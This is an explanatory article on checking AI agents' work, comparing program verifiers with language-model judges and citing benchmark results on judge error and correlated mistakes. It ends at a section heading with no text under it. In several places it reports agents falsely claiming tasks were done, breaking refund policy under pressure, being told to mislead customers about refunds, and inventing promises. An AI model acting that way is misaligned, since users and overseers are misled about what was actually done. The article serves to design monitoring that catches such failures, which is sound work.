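# Checking an AI agent's work: when to use a program and when to use another model call

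## Two ways to check an agent's output

An AI agent is software in which a large language model carries out a task by using tools, for example to read files, run commands, query a database or send messages. It continues until the model reports that the task is finished, but that report can be false. An agent may write "your flight has been booked" without having booked anything, and the message alone doesn't show whether the booking exists. People who run agents therefore add two kinds of checks. A *model check* is a further call to a language model to judge or criticise the output. A *non-learned verifier*, such as a compiler or a database lookup, checks the output using program logic instead of a trained model. The two kinds differ in cost, in the mistakes they miss and in the evidence they leave.

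### Inside an agent pipeline

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message without a tool request.

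Engineers call the surrounding program the harness. Larger systems string several steps together. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, draws them as graphs in which some nodes call a model, some call a fixed function and some branch on a stored value. All of these are *agent pipelines*, sequences of steps in which a language model plans, calls tools and passes results on, while ordinary program code runs the sequence.

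The model produces only text, and the harness carries out the actions it requests, such as deleting a file or sending money. Plain code can therefore check a request before acting on it. Anthropic's guide to hooks, the points in its coding agent Claude Code where a user can attach a check, describes this place for a check and two others. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it, for example when the agent tries to edit a protected file. A hook that runs after the call can inspect the result but cannot undo it. A hook that runs when the agent is about to stop can send it back to work. A checker's verdict is *binding* when the harness enforces it, so that the agent cannot proceed past a refusal.

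When an agent handles refunds, checking its final message is too late, because the money has already been sent. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. It also warns that when several agents work together in OpenAI's toolkit, a check on the final answer runs only for the agent that writes it, so it misses what the other agents did.

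The choice of where a check runs is separate from the choice of what kind of check to use. The same hook in Claude Code can run a shell script, ask a model a single yes-or-no question, or start a second agent that reads files and runs commands before it decides.

### Model checks

The easiest model check to set up is *self-critique*, in which the model that produced the output also reviews it. A developer can instead have a second model review the output. A *judge* is any language model prompted to give a verdict or a score, whether or not it produced the output. A *panel* is several judges whose votes a program combines, usually by majority. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the single judge to work by Zheng and colleagues in 2023 and the panel to Verga and colleagues in 2024.

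A judge typically receives the output, a rubric, and perhaps the record of how the agent got there. It can assess qualities that nobody knows how to check with code. In a refund case, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has a judge assess whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Anthropic also notes that a judge's verdict can change from run to run, and that a judge costs more than code and needs calibration against human graders.

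Another weakness of self-critique is that the agent approves its own work. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) treats separating the maker from the checker as the standard way to make a pipeline that relies on a judge more reliable. A second model helps more if its errors differ from the first model's.

### Five families of non-learned verifier

Programs that check an agent's work fall into five families:

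- **Compilers and tests** translate or run the code. A test submits an empty password to a login function and passes only if the function refuses it.
- **Schema validators** compare the form of an output with a declared structure. A refund request must contain an order number and a positive amount.
- **Database lookups** compare a stated fact with a stored record. The program confirms that the order exists and belongs to this customer.
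- **Formal checkers** apply rules of logic or mathematics. A plan validator steps through a delivery plan and confirms that each truck is where the next action needs it.
- **Inspection of the resulting state** reads what the agent left behind. After the agent announces a refund, a query looks for the refund in the payments table.

State inspection is the clearest example of a program using evidence that a judge often lacks. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested both kinds of check on 120 runs of agents that operate desktop software. A hard-coded verifier that read the exact state of the application matched the human verdict on 113 runs, while a judge working from screenshots and the action record matched it on 95. Part of that gap comes from the difference in evidence, so a judge with access to the same application state might do better.

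Many pipelines use both kinds of check. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents that answer questions in planned steps, runs up to eleven program checks on the plan and up to seven on the answer, such as whether the plan can be parsed, whether the tools it names exist and whether the answer has the right type. It calls a model judge only when those checks cannot decide, to assess whether the evidence entails the answer. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), language models may propose what to check and may audit the evidence, but only a fixed program can award a pass, and it reports any check that fails or cannot run as "not verified". A pipeline can also use *abstention*, which means ending the task by declining, with a stated reason, instead of delivering unchecked work.

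### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker of either kind can make two mistakes. It can pass a wrong output, which is a *false acceptance*, or refuse a right one, which is a *false rejection*. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are right, and a checker sorts them like this (the counts are invented for illustration):

| | Checker accepts | Checker refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
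| Output is right | 720 | 80 (false rejections) | 800 |
| Output is wrong | 30 (false acceptances) | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The rate of false acceptance, *f*, is the share of wrong outputs that pass, which here is 30 of 200, or 15%. The share of right outputs that pass, *t*, is 720 of 800, or 90%, so the false rejection rate is 10%. Because the user sees only accepted outputs, the user most wants to know the *precision of acceptance*, the share of accepted outputs that are right. Here it is 720 of 750, or 96%.

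In general, if a share *r* of all outputs is right before any checking, then the accepted outputs consist of a right part, *rt*, and a wrong part, (1 − *r*)*f*, so that

precision = *rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Precision therefore depends on the agent as well as on the checker. If the same checker is used on a weaker agent that gets only 300 of 1,000 outputs right, it accepts 270 right outputs and 105 wrong ones, and precision drops to 72%.

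The formula is easier to grasp as odds. Dividing the share of outputs that are right and approved by the share that are wrong and approved gives *r*/(1 − *r*) × *t*/*f*. The checker's approval therefore multiplies the odds that an output is right by *t*/*f*, which is 6 in this example. For the stronger agent, this raises the odds from 4:1 to 24:1. If a checker refuses 85% of wrong outputs but also 85% of right ones, *t* equals *f* and its approval doesn't change the odds.

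The log of a deployed agent shows only the bottom row of the table, 750 accepted and 250 refused. Filling in the rest requires knowing which outputs were right. Benchmarks come with a *reference answer*, a known correct answer to compare each output with. Deployed agents usually have none, so their operators have to estimate *f* and *t* from a labelled sample.

### Repeatable and still wrong

A test suite run twice on the same code in the same environment should return the same verdict. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, names exact reproducibility and low cost as the merits of program checks, whereas judges add random variation to the score. But repeatability gives no information about *f* or *t*. A program tests only its *specification*, the requirements for the output written in the form the program tests, so it cannot catch errors that the specification doesn't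 cover.

In Anthropic's example of a coding task, an agent must repair a login system that lets people in with an empty password. The required tests submit an empty password and a missing one, and pass only if the system refuses both. Another check looks for a "blocked" event in the security log, and another confirms that the agent read the relevant files, edited something and ran the tests. A repair that refused every password, including correct ones, would pass all of these checks. A test that a valid user can still log in would catch it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software repairs, guards against this kind of error by requiring a repair to fix the failing tests and leave the existing ones passing.

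Omissions in a test lead to false acceptances, and rules that demand too much lead to false rejections. An Anthropic article reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found that a test could expect a script at a file path the task had never mentioned, so an agent could fail through no fault of its own. The article also describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

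*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* ranks checks in five steps, with deterministic assertions at the top, then rules and schemas, then tests and deployment, and below them the model judge and the human. That order seems right for repeatability, but it holds for trustworthiness only where the specification covers what matters in the task. An exact check of the wrong property can be worse than a judge's rough assessment of the right one. A program is easier to fix than a judge, though, because its mistakes recur in the same form. A developer who finds one can add the missing rule and rerun every earlier case.

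### From generate-and-test to LLM-Modulo

In generate-and-test, a method much older than language models, one component proposes candidates and another accepts or rejects them. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version in which a language model suggests a plan and a set of critics checks it. *Hard* critics check correctness, including whether each action is possible when its turn comes, whether the timing works and whether there are enough resources. *Soft* critics judge qualities such as style and preference, and these can be language models. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections, which may range from a bare "try again" to a full list of errors, and prompts the model for another plan.

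Two guarantees come apart in this design. *Soundness* means that no wrong plan gets through, so that the false-acceptance cell of the table is empty, and it comes from the critics. *Completeness* means that the system finds a right plan whenever there is one, and it depends on the model's ability to propose it. The early results show the difference. In Blocks World, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks, feedback from a plan validator called VAL brought success to 82% within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, success stayed at about 10%, because the model rarely proposed anything workable. Even then, any plan that the system did return was correct by the validator's model of the puzzle. (If that model misdescribes the world, the guarantee goes with it.)

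Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that language models could neither plan nor verify by themselves. They cited an experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own solutions to graph-colouring problems and did worse than with no review, partly because it failed to recognise correct solutions and moved on to wrong ones. That evidence concerns models of 2023 and 2024, and the broad claim about what models can do is now dated. The case for outside critics does not depend on that claim, because a sound critic rejects a wrong plan however capable the model that wrote it.

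Kambhampati (2024) observes in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that nobody can write a sound verifier for work such as essay writing, so it is also hard to show that a model's criticism of that work is bad. Model checks may therefore look most convincing on the tasks where they are hardest to test.

### Shared blind spots

A model check helps with oversight only to the extent that the checker fails on different cases from the model it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define *false agreement* as the event that two models both accept the same false claim. If their false acceptance rates are *f*₁ and *f*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

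false agreement = *f*₁*f*₂ + ρ√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the better model's errors all lie within the other's, 5% get past both, ten times as many, although each model is as accurate as before. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured in models' text verdicts, about 2.1% would get past both.

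Gorbett and colleagues found that taking the judge from another developer did little to reduce false agreement across 15 open-weight models. They used simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly. The models judged a fixed set of claims, and their errors may overlap more when one model reviews another's writing.

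Adding more judges runs into the same problem. Kohli had nine judges from seven model families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators per question. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better models probably won't fix this by themselves, because both *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

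A compiler or a database was not trained on the text that trained the agent, so it has no particular reason to fail on the same cases. This is the main argument for checking an agent's work with a program instead of another model, but it is weaker when a language model writes the program. For example, a model that overlooks valid users when it fixes a login system can overlook them again when it writes the tests.

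## Splitting a task into claims and finding what can settle each

A single rule can need both kinds of checker. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can tell whether a disclosure was on time by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If the firm gives the whole rule to a model, it pays for a model call to compare dates. If it gives the whole rule to a program, the program will pass any disclosure that mentions a conflict. It is better to split the rule and choose a checker for each part.

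### From a task to a list of claims

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down what would make the output acceptable.
2. Split that description into single claims, each with a yes-or-no answer, and note how the answers combine.
3. Ask four questions about each claim:
   - Can a developer state it as a condition on data that a program can read?
   - Is there a source of truth that the agent did not write?
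   - Does the condition admit every valid output?
   - Does the volume of work, or the harm from a mistake, justify building the check?
4. Give a program the claims that pass all four questions. Give each of the others to a judge as one narrow question, or to a person.

A program is the first choice for checking a claim because it is faster and more repeatable than a model call. Anthropic's developer documentation puts code-based grading first for the same reasons. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) recommends separating machine-checkable rules from those that require interpreting meaning, so that each goes to a suitable mechanism.

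A claim is ready for a checker when two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it, which is Anthropic's test for a good evaluation task. Some written criteria fail this test. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed about 6% of the criteria they had collected from existing benchmarks because they asked for a subjective preference, depended on information that nobody had supplied, or combined several independent conditions. For example, a checker can't verify that an answer uses the "most up-to-date" information until someone specifies a source and a date.

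It is easy to mistake the agent's own entry for a source of truth. Rhodes describes a credit agent that must not set a field called "customer consent logged" to true unless the customer has explicitly consented. A program can't check this rule by reading the field alone, because the agent fills in the field. The program would only be comparing the agent's account with itself. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking proposed actions against a separate store of records, which plain code fills only from successful read calls. After the agent changes a record, the stored copy stays the same until the agent reads the record again.

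People other than the agent can have an interest in the answer. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer says in a support ticket comment that an employee promised a full refund. Although the comment is stored in the company's own system, it is only the customer's claim.

Small differences in form often determine whether a condition accepts every valid output. *TimeWarp* converts answers to a standard form before comparing them, and its programs then agree with a model judge on 99.87% of verdicts. Volume also matters, since a shop that handles four refunds a week can have someone read them, while one that handles thousands will soon recover the cost of writing a program to compare dates.

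A judge should assess the claims left for it one at a time. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria about a long coding record into one call, all six models they tested became less accurate, often by ten points or more. On research reports, which were much shorter, the effect was small and mixed. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark that uses judges only where code won't do. It gives them one tightly framed question at a time and combines the answers with code. Anthropic also advises letting a judge answer "Unknown" so that it doesn't have to guess.

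The drawback of splitting a task is that small error rates accumulate over many claims. In *OpenComputer*, the program agreed with human annotators on 97.3% of single checklist items and the judge on 92.2%, a much narrower gap than on whole tasks. At those rates, if a task had five claims and errors were independent, the program would get all five right 87% of the time and the judge 67%.

A person should do the sorting when there are few enough rules to sort by hand. Rhodes had four models label conditions as settled by a fixed procedure or in need of judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, their agreement fell to a kappa between 0.20 and 0.50 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). On the rules of a working credit agent, all four erred in the same direction, labelling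 between 29% and 71% of the judgement conditions as checkable by code. Longer instructions with worked examples did not reduce the disagreement on those rules.

Only 24 of the credit agent's conditions needed judgement, and the models included older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so the direction of the error is better supported than its size. That direction is the more dangerous one, because an unnecessary judge shows up on the bill, while a program that passes a claim it cannot settle produces a verdict that looks like any other. Rhodes addresses firms that face thousands of rules written by regulators, too many to sort by hand. In a shop with thirty refund rules, a person should sort them, and can also catch requirements that a model dropped or distorted when extracting them from the policy.

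### A refund request, claim by claim

In an invented case, a customer paid €80 for headphones that arrived 41 days ago. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery, or within 90 days if the item arrived faulty. The customer writes, "The left side has been silent since I opened the box." The agent prepares an €80 refund and drafts a reply.

| Claim | Checker | Evidence | What stays unchecked |
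|---|---|---|---|
| The refund call has the required fields and types | Schema validator | The tool's declared format | Whether the values are true |
| The order exists and belongs to this customer | Database lookup | Order record and login session | Whether the customer meant this order |
| The amount is no more than the price paid, less earlier refunds | Comparison in code | Payment records | Whether the policy allows less |
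| The money goes back to the original payment method | Comparison in code | Payment records | Whether that card still works |
| The request came within 30 days of delivery | Date comparison | Delivery record and ticket timestamp | Errors in the delivery record |
| The reason fits the exception for faulty items | Judge, with a person for large or doubtful cases | The customer's message and the clause | Whether the customer's account is true |
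| The reply describes only what has happened | Code for amount and status, a judge for the rest | Payments table and reply | Promises that the judge overlooks |
| The reply is courteous | Judge | The reply | Whether the reply is true |

This request fails the date comparison, but the refund is still right if the exception applies. The pipeline should therefore require either the 30-day window or a fault on arrival within 90 days, along with everything else in the table. If it required every row, it would refuse every customer with faulty headphones after day 30.

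Published systems already check several of these claims with code. Uddin and colleagues wrote 12 conditions for a retail agent, including that the order belongs to the logged-in user, that a return concerns a delivered order, and that the refund goes to a payment method found in the records. They also point out that the schema validator isn't enough, because a call can be valid in form and still break the shop's policy.

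The payment method should have its own row because customers argue about it. In a test case from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a customer threatens to complain and demands a refund to a PayPal account, although the policy allows only the original payment method or a gift card. Agents built on strong models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke the policy even though it was in their instructions. When the rule was written as a condition on the refund tool, the agent refused the PayPal refund and passed the case to a human.

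The table separates courtesy from truth because a polite reply can be false. In another task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the operator tells the agent to hide refused refunds by saying that Finance is handling them. The policy rules out the refund in this task, and nobody has sent Finance anything, so that reply would be false. A judge that scores only tone could still give it full marks.

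Promises that an agent invents are hard to catch with either a program or a model call. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk and inserted one fault at a time into correct runs. A checker with eight rules caught every fault of four types, such as a refund without an eligibility check. It caught none of the 50 replies with an invented promise, because none of its rules covered the reply's text. A small judge model, told to check each step, caught 9 of the 50. The replies used four different promises, and the judge caught one of them every time but the other three in only 1 of 42 runs combined.

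The shop can leave the judge less to check by having code copy the amount and the refund's status from the payments table into the reply. The judge then only has to decide whether the free text promises anything beyond a given list of completed actions. That question may work better than a general instruction to check everything, but the shop would have to measure whether it does.

### Making a vague claim checkable

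Deciding whether a reason fits an exception clause takes a judge, but a program can settle part of the question. The shop can require the agent to name the clause it relies on and quote the customer's exact words. A program then confirms that the clause exists and that the quotation appears, character for character, in the message stored by the ticket system, so the agent can't invent a complaint.

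The program cannot check what the quotation means. Suppose another customer writes, "I thought the left side was dead on arrival, but it was my phone. I just don't like the sound." An agent could quote "the left side was dead on arrival" and pass the program's check. The judge needs the whole message as well as the quotation, and a question such as "Does the customer state that the headphones were faulty when they arrived?" Even a correct yes would not show that the customer is telling the truth. The shop would have to inspect the returned item or decide to take customers at their word below a certain amount.

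Some attempts to make a claim checkable by a program still leave the judgement to a model. Rhodes had a model turn rules into small programs, one of which only checked that a value called "agent gave restructuring advice" was false. The comparison is exact, but a model has to read the conversation and fill in the value, which is the hard part. A refund pipeline with a model-written field called "item faulty" has the same weakness. Repeating the extraction doesn't expose this weakness. Rhodes extracted each value five times, and the consistency of the results was no better than chance at separating rules that code could settle from rules that needed judgement.

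### Two published ladders

Two publications from the summer of 2026 rank checks by strength. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (July) uses five levels, from exact assertions at level 1 to a person's approval at level 5. Levels 1 and 2 can run unattended. A model judge's verdict, at level 4, is an opinion and should not be reported as a level 1 result.

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders* (August), numbers the levels the other way round, from weakest to strongest, and sorts them by where the standard of correctness comes from:

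- **L0:** a language model declares the output correct.
- **L1:** a fixed rule, derived from the text of the task, decides.
- **L2:** the verdict rests on an independent source, such as a known answer, a measurement or the result of running something.
- **L3 and L4:** the check can also show that nothing is missing, for one property (L3) or for a whole domain (L4).
- **L5:** the check could do this for any property whatever, which Yin argues is impossible.

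Applied to the refund example, the two sets of definitions give these results:

| Check | *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* | *Grading the Graders* |
|---|---|---|
| The schema accepts the call | 2 | L1 |
| The amount is within the price that the agent wrote in its notes | 1 | L0 |
| The amount is within the price in the payment record | 1 | L2 |
| The quotation appears in the customer's message | 1 | L1 |
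| A judge finds that the reason fits the exception | 4 | L0 |
| A manager's approval is on file | 5 | L2, for authorisation only |

The five-level ladder mostly ranks checkers by type, while Yin ranks them by the ground truth behind their verdicts. The two comparisons of the amount run the same line of code and are both at level 1 on the ladder, but only the one that reads the payment record can catch an invented price. Yin also doesn't count a second model's opinion as an independent source, because that model's errors may have the same origin as the agent's.

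Neither ladder strictly follows one principle. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* puts tests at level 3 because their results arrive late, although a test run ends in an exit code, which belongs at level 1. Yin's upper levels add a second consideration, completeness. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on every eligible item in an order, and the agent refunds two out of three. Each refund passes its checks, but those checks don't detect the missing one. To catch the omission, a program would have to list the eligible items itself and compare that list with the refunds. Yin ran into the same issue in mathematics, when an agent answered 2 to a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2, and substituting 2 into the problem confirmed the answer.

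Yin further divides independent sources by what they can prove, which is useful for checking refunds. A manager's recorded approval proves that someone authorised the payment, the order record proves facts about the purchase, and the payments table proves that the refund happened. A pipeline that accepts the approval as proof of the purchase facts and the refund can report a refund that the customer never receives.

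A high level on either ladder does not guarantee a low error rate. Yin says this too, and tested a model-run input filter that ranks at L0 yet blocked every attack tried on it. Classifiers can also disagree about a check's level. Language models that followed Yin's written procedure agreed well with one another (kappa 0.77 to 0.84) but only moderately with Yin (0.43 to 0.55), and no other person has tried it. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, a position paper, classified 50 published agent loops and found that 70% relied mainly on checks at levels 1 and 2 and 22% on a model judge. It did not measure whether those checks read trustworthy data. For the refund desk, Yin's question about the source should come first, and the five-level ladder then helps to decide which checks can run unattended.

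### Two ways to choose wrongly

One error is to test a convenient stand-in for the claim, usually something that a program can read easily and that matches the real requirement most of the time. Anthropic's illustrative refund test caps the amount at 100, which is reasonable for a single test case with a known order, but on live orders the cap would pass a €100 refund on a €20 purchase. The table's condition that the refund must not exceed the price paid is better, but it is also a stand-in if the shop charges a restocking fee. With an €8 fee, the right refund on an €80 order is €72, but the condition would still pass €80. A quick way to find a stand-in is to try to describe a wrong output that would pass.

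The other error is to apply a rigid rule to a claim with many valid answers. On CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, one grader marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% at first and 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

Rules about the sequence of an agent's steps are common. Mohammadi's eight rules missed a fault in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. Adding a rule that required a fixed sequence of tool calls caught all 50 instances of this fault without flagging any correct scripted run. But the added rule also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the eight rules had passed, probably because real agents don't follow one fixed sequence.

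Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced instead of the path it took. This works for most claims, but not when the path is itself a requirement. If an agent refunds the right amount without checking eligibility, the payment and the reply look correct, and only a rule about the steps will catch the omission. That rule should require only what the policy requires, an eligibility check at some point before the refund, and allow the other steps in any order.

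## What another model call catches and misses

A shop that leaves its faulty-headphones exception to a judge needs to know how often the judge will pass wrong output and how often it will reject correct output. Published error rates help only if they come from a set-up like the shop's. On the same block-stacking puzzle, GPT-4 passed 84% of wrong plans in one experiment and 19% in another. The rates change with the model, the prompt's wording, the evidence the judge can see, and whether the judge wrote the output.

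### Self-critique in 2023 and 2024

Huang and colleagues had models review and revise their own answers without outside feedback (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023). GPT-4 and Llama 2 both became less accurate on school arithmetic and common-sense questions, so the revisions must have changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Stronger models tended to lose less accuracy, according to a summary by Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, 2025).

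In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested self-critique on 100 Blocks World problems, where the validator VAL can check whether a plan works. One GPT-4 call proposed a plan and another reviewed it, repeating until the reviewer approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. The final plan was correct in 55 cases, compared with 40 when GPT-4 had a single attempt and 88 when VAL replaced the reviewer. Some of the gain from 40 to 55 may come from having more attempts. The reviewer approved 54 of the 55 correct plans but also 38 of the 45 wrong ones, so only 59% of the plans it approved were correct.

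The 38 out of 45 figure probably overstates how often GPT-4 would pass a wrong plan on first review. The loop stopped at the first approval, so the count leaves out any wrong plans the reviewer had rejected in earlier rounds. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), GPT-4 judged 500 Blocks World plans and passed 18.6% of the wrong ones. Even at that rate, a judge reviewing 15 wrong plans would have a 95% chance of passing at least one, if its verdicts were independent.

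Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati also separated three jobs that self-critique combines: deciding whether a solution is right, explaining what is wrong with it, and using the explanation to improve it. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks. In Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The other two tasks were Blocks World and a version of it with disguised names. The table gives the share of problems solved under each arrangement and GPT-4's error rates as a judge.

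| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Program that names the first error | Program, 15 fresh attempts | Wrong solutions GPT-4 passed | Right solutions GPT-4 refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocks World | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Disguised Blocks World | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

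Self-critique failed on graph colouring and the disguised puzzle because GPT-4 rejected nearly every right solution. Its approval of a colouring was even slight evidence that the colouring was wrong, because it approved 6.5% of wrong colourings and only 4.2% of right ones. On Game of 24, GPT-4's approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 7.6, but self-critique still did badly because GPT-4 solved so few problems that an approved first attempt would be right only 29% of the time.

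GPT-4's explanations were also poor. It objected to colourings by citing links that did not exist, and in Game of 24 it worked out that some expressions equalled 24 and still marked them wrong. When a program gave the feedback, a full list of errors helped no more than the first error alone. On two tasks, GPT-4 did slightly better without this feedback, when it tried the original prompt up to 15 times and a program picked out a correct answer. In ordinary Blocks World, however, it scored 19 points higher when told the first error than when it made fresh attempts, so the content of feedback sometimes matters.

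### What newer models and better prompts changed

Bohnet and colleagues returned to Blocks World in December 2025, using models from October 2024, and got a very different result. Without a validator, self-critique raised the share of problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved from 49.8% to 89.3%. With feedback from a validator, the model solved 91.5%. On a set of delivery-planning problems, its share rose from 60.7% to 93.2% with self-critique and to 95.0% with the validator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% on Blocks World, while the much smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve there.

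Much of the gain came from the prompt, which gave the judge the rules of the puzzle and a three-step procedure for each action: look up its preconditions, check whether they hold, and write down the resulting state. On problems with up to seven blocks, this raised success from about 56% without review to 79.5%. Removing the rules lowered success to 74.4%, and removing the procedure as well lowered it to 64.0%. With only a general request to verify the plan by reasoning in writing, success was 57.5%. The 2023 prompt contained the rules but not the procedure, which may have limited GPT-4's performance.

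Reviewing each plan more than once also helped. With a few worked examples in the prompt, a single review per plan led to 79.7% success. Requiring two reviews to both approve the plan raised this to 84.5%, and requiring a majority of five raised it to 84.6%. Both methods took about twice as many model calls in total as a single review. The remaining errors were mostly bad plans that the reviews approved.

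A judge that follows this procedure performs the same check that VAL performs in code. Mathematical proofs in ordinary prose are a better test of what a model check can add, because no program can read them reliably. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge proofs for Olympiad-level problems. Language models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them. The judges saw each problem and its proof, but no grading rubric or reference solution.

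They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%, and GPT-4 scored about 49% on the 2024 colouring problems. On the proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 87.7%, and Qwen3.5-35B, a small open-weight model, scored lowest at 76.6%. The small models' main weakness was accepting wrong proofs, where they averaged 13 points worse than the large models. The two groups barely differed in how often they rejected correct proofs. A small model sometimes repeated a flawed step and endorsed it, or filled a gap in the proof with its own argument and then accepted the proof.

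A strict instruction to grade step by step, much like the one that had helped with block-stacking plans, made the judges reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge that looks at each step alone can miss how the whole proof resolves an apparent inconsistency. This can't happen in a block-stacking plan, because each action is either possible when its turn comes or it isn't. Developers therefore can't assume that a checking procedure that suits one kind of work will suit another.

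Combining several prompts worked better than searching for the best one. One prompt made use of the judge's bad habit of repairing proofs by asking it to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. The strictest prompts rejected too many correct proofs to be used alone, with false rejection rates of up to 37.3%. The final arrangement made 12 calls per proof and required eight approvals. It raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one dataset. The share of proofs on which three repeated verdicts agreed also rose, from 76.8% to 92.0%. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* likewise treats missed errors as the main problem, and goes further by rejecting a solution if any of several parallel judges finds a flaw.

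These results overturn the broad 2023 conclusion that a model cannot improve its own work without outside feedback. They also show that a model can often recognise a correct solution to a hard problem without a reference answer, which GPT-4 failed to do on the colouring problems. A sound program, where one exists, still has an advantage. Bohnet and colleagues' validator did better than self-critique on every planning set they compared except the disguised puzzle, where the difference was half a point. On the problems with up to seven blocks, the validator was ahead by 13 points.

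### A rule checker and a model on the same benchmark

MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, offers a direct comparison between the two kinds of checker. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to reward models during training, and report figures from Cai and colleagues:

| Checker | Right answers refused | Wrong answers passed |
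|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

If an agent gets 80% of its answers right, these rates imply that 91% of the answers the model accepts are right, compared with all of those the rule checker accepts. How fair this comparison is depends on what each checker was given. The rule checker had a reference answer, because this kind of checker works by comparing the final answer with one. Gupta and Joshi describe model-based verifiers in general as judging against a reference, but they do not specify whether Cai and colleagues' model had one. If it did, its errors were in telling whether two answers match, which is a fairly simple job. If it did not, it had to work out whether the answer was right, and the rule checker's advantage came partly from having the reference.

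The rule checker made no mistakes on wrong answers, but that result does not carry over to a deployed agent when there is no reference answer to check against. For a refund desk, the figures are more relevant to a claim such as the amount, which can be checked against a payment record, than to the customer's reason for requesting the refund.

Some models are more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi mention a small specialised model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. They conclude that which kind of error a checker tends to make depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

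Judges can also approve outputs that contain no answer, a mistake no answer-matching rule would make. In tests that Gupta and Joshi collected, judges sometimes approved a lone punctuation mark or a phrase such as "Thought process:". Such outputs raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. A program can catch the crudest cases before the judge runs by rejecting any output that is empty or lacks a required field.

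### Why a model accepts its own mistakes

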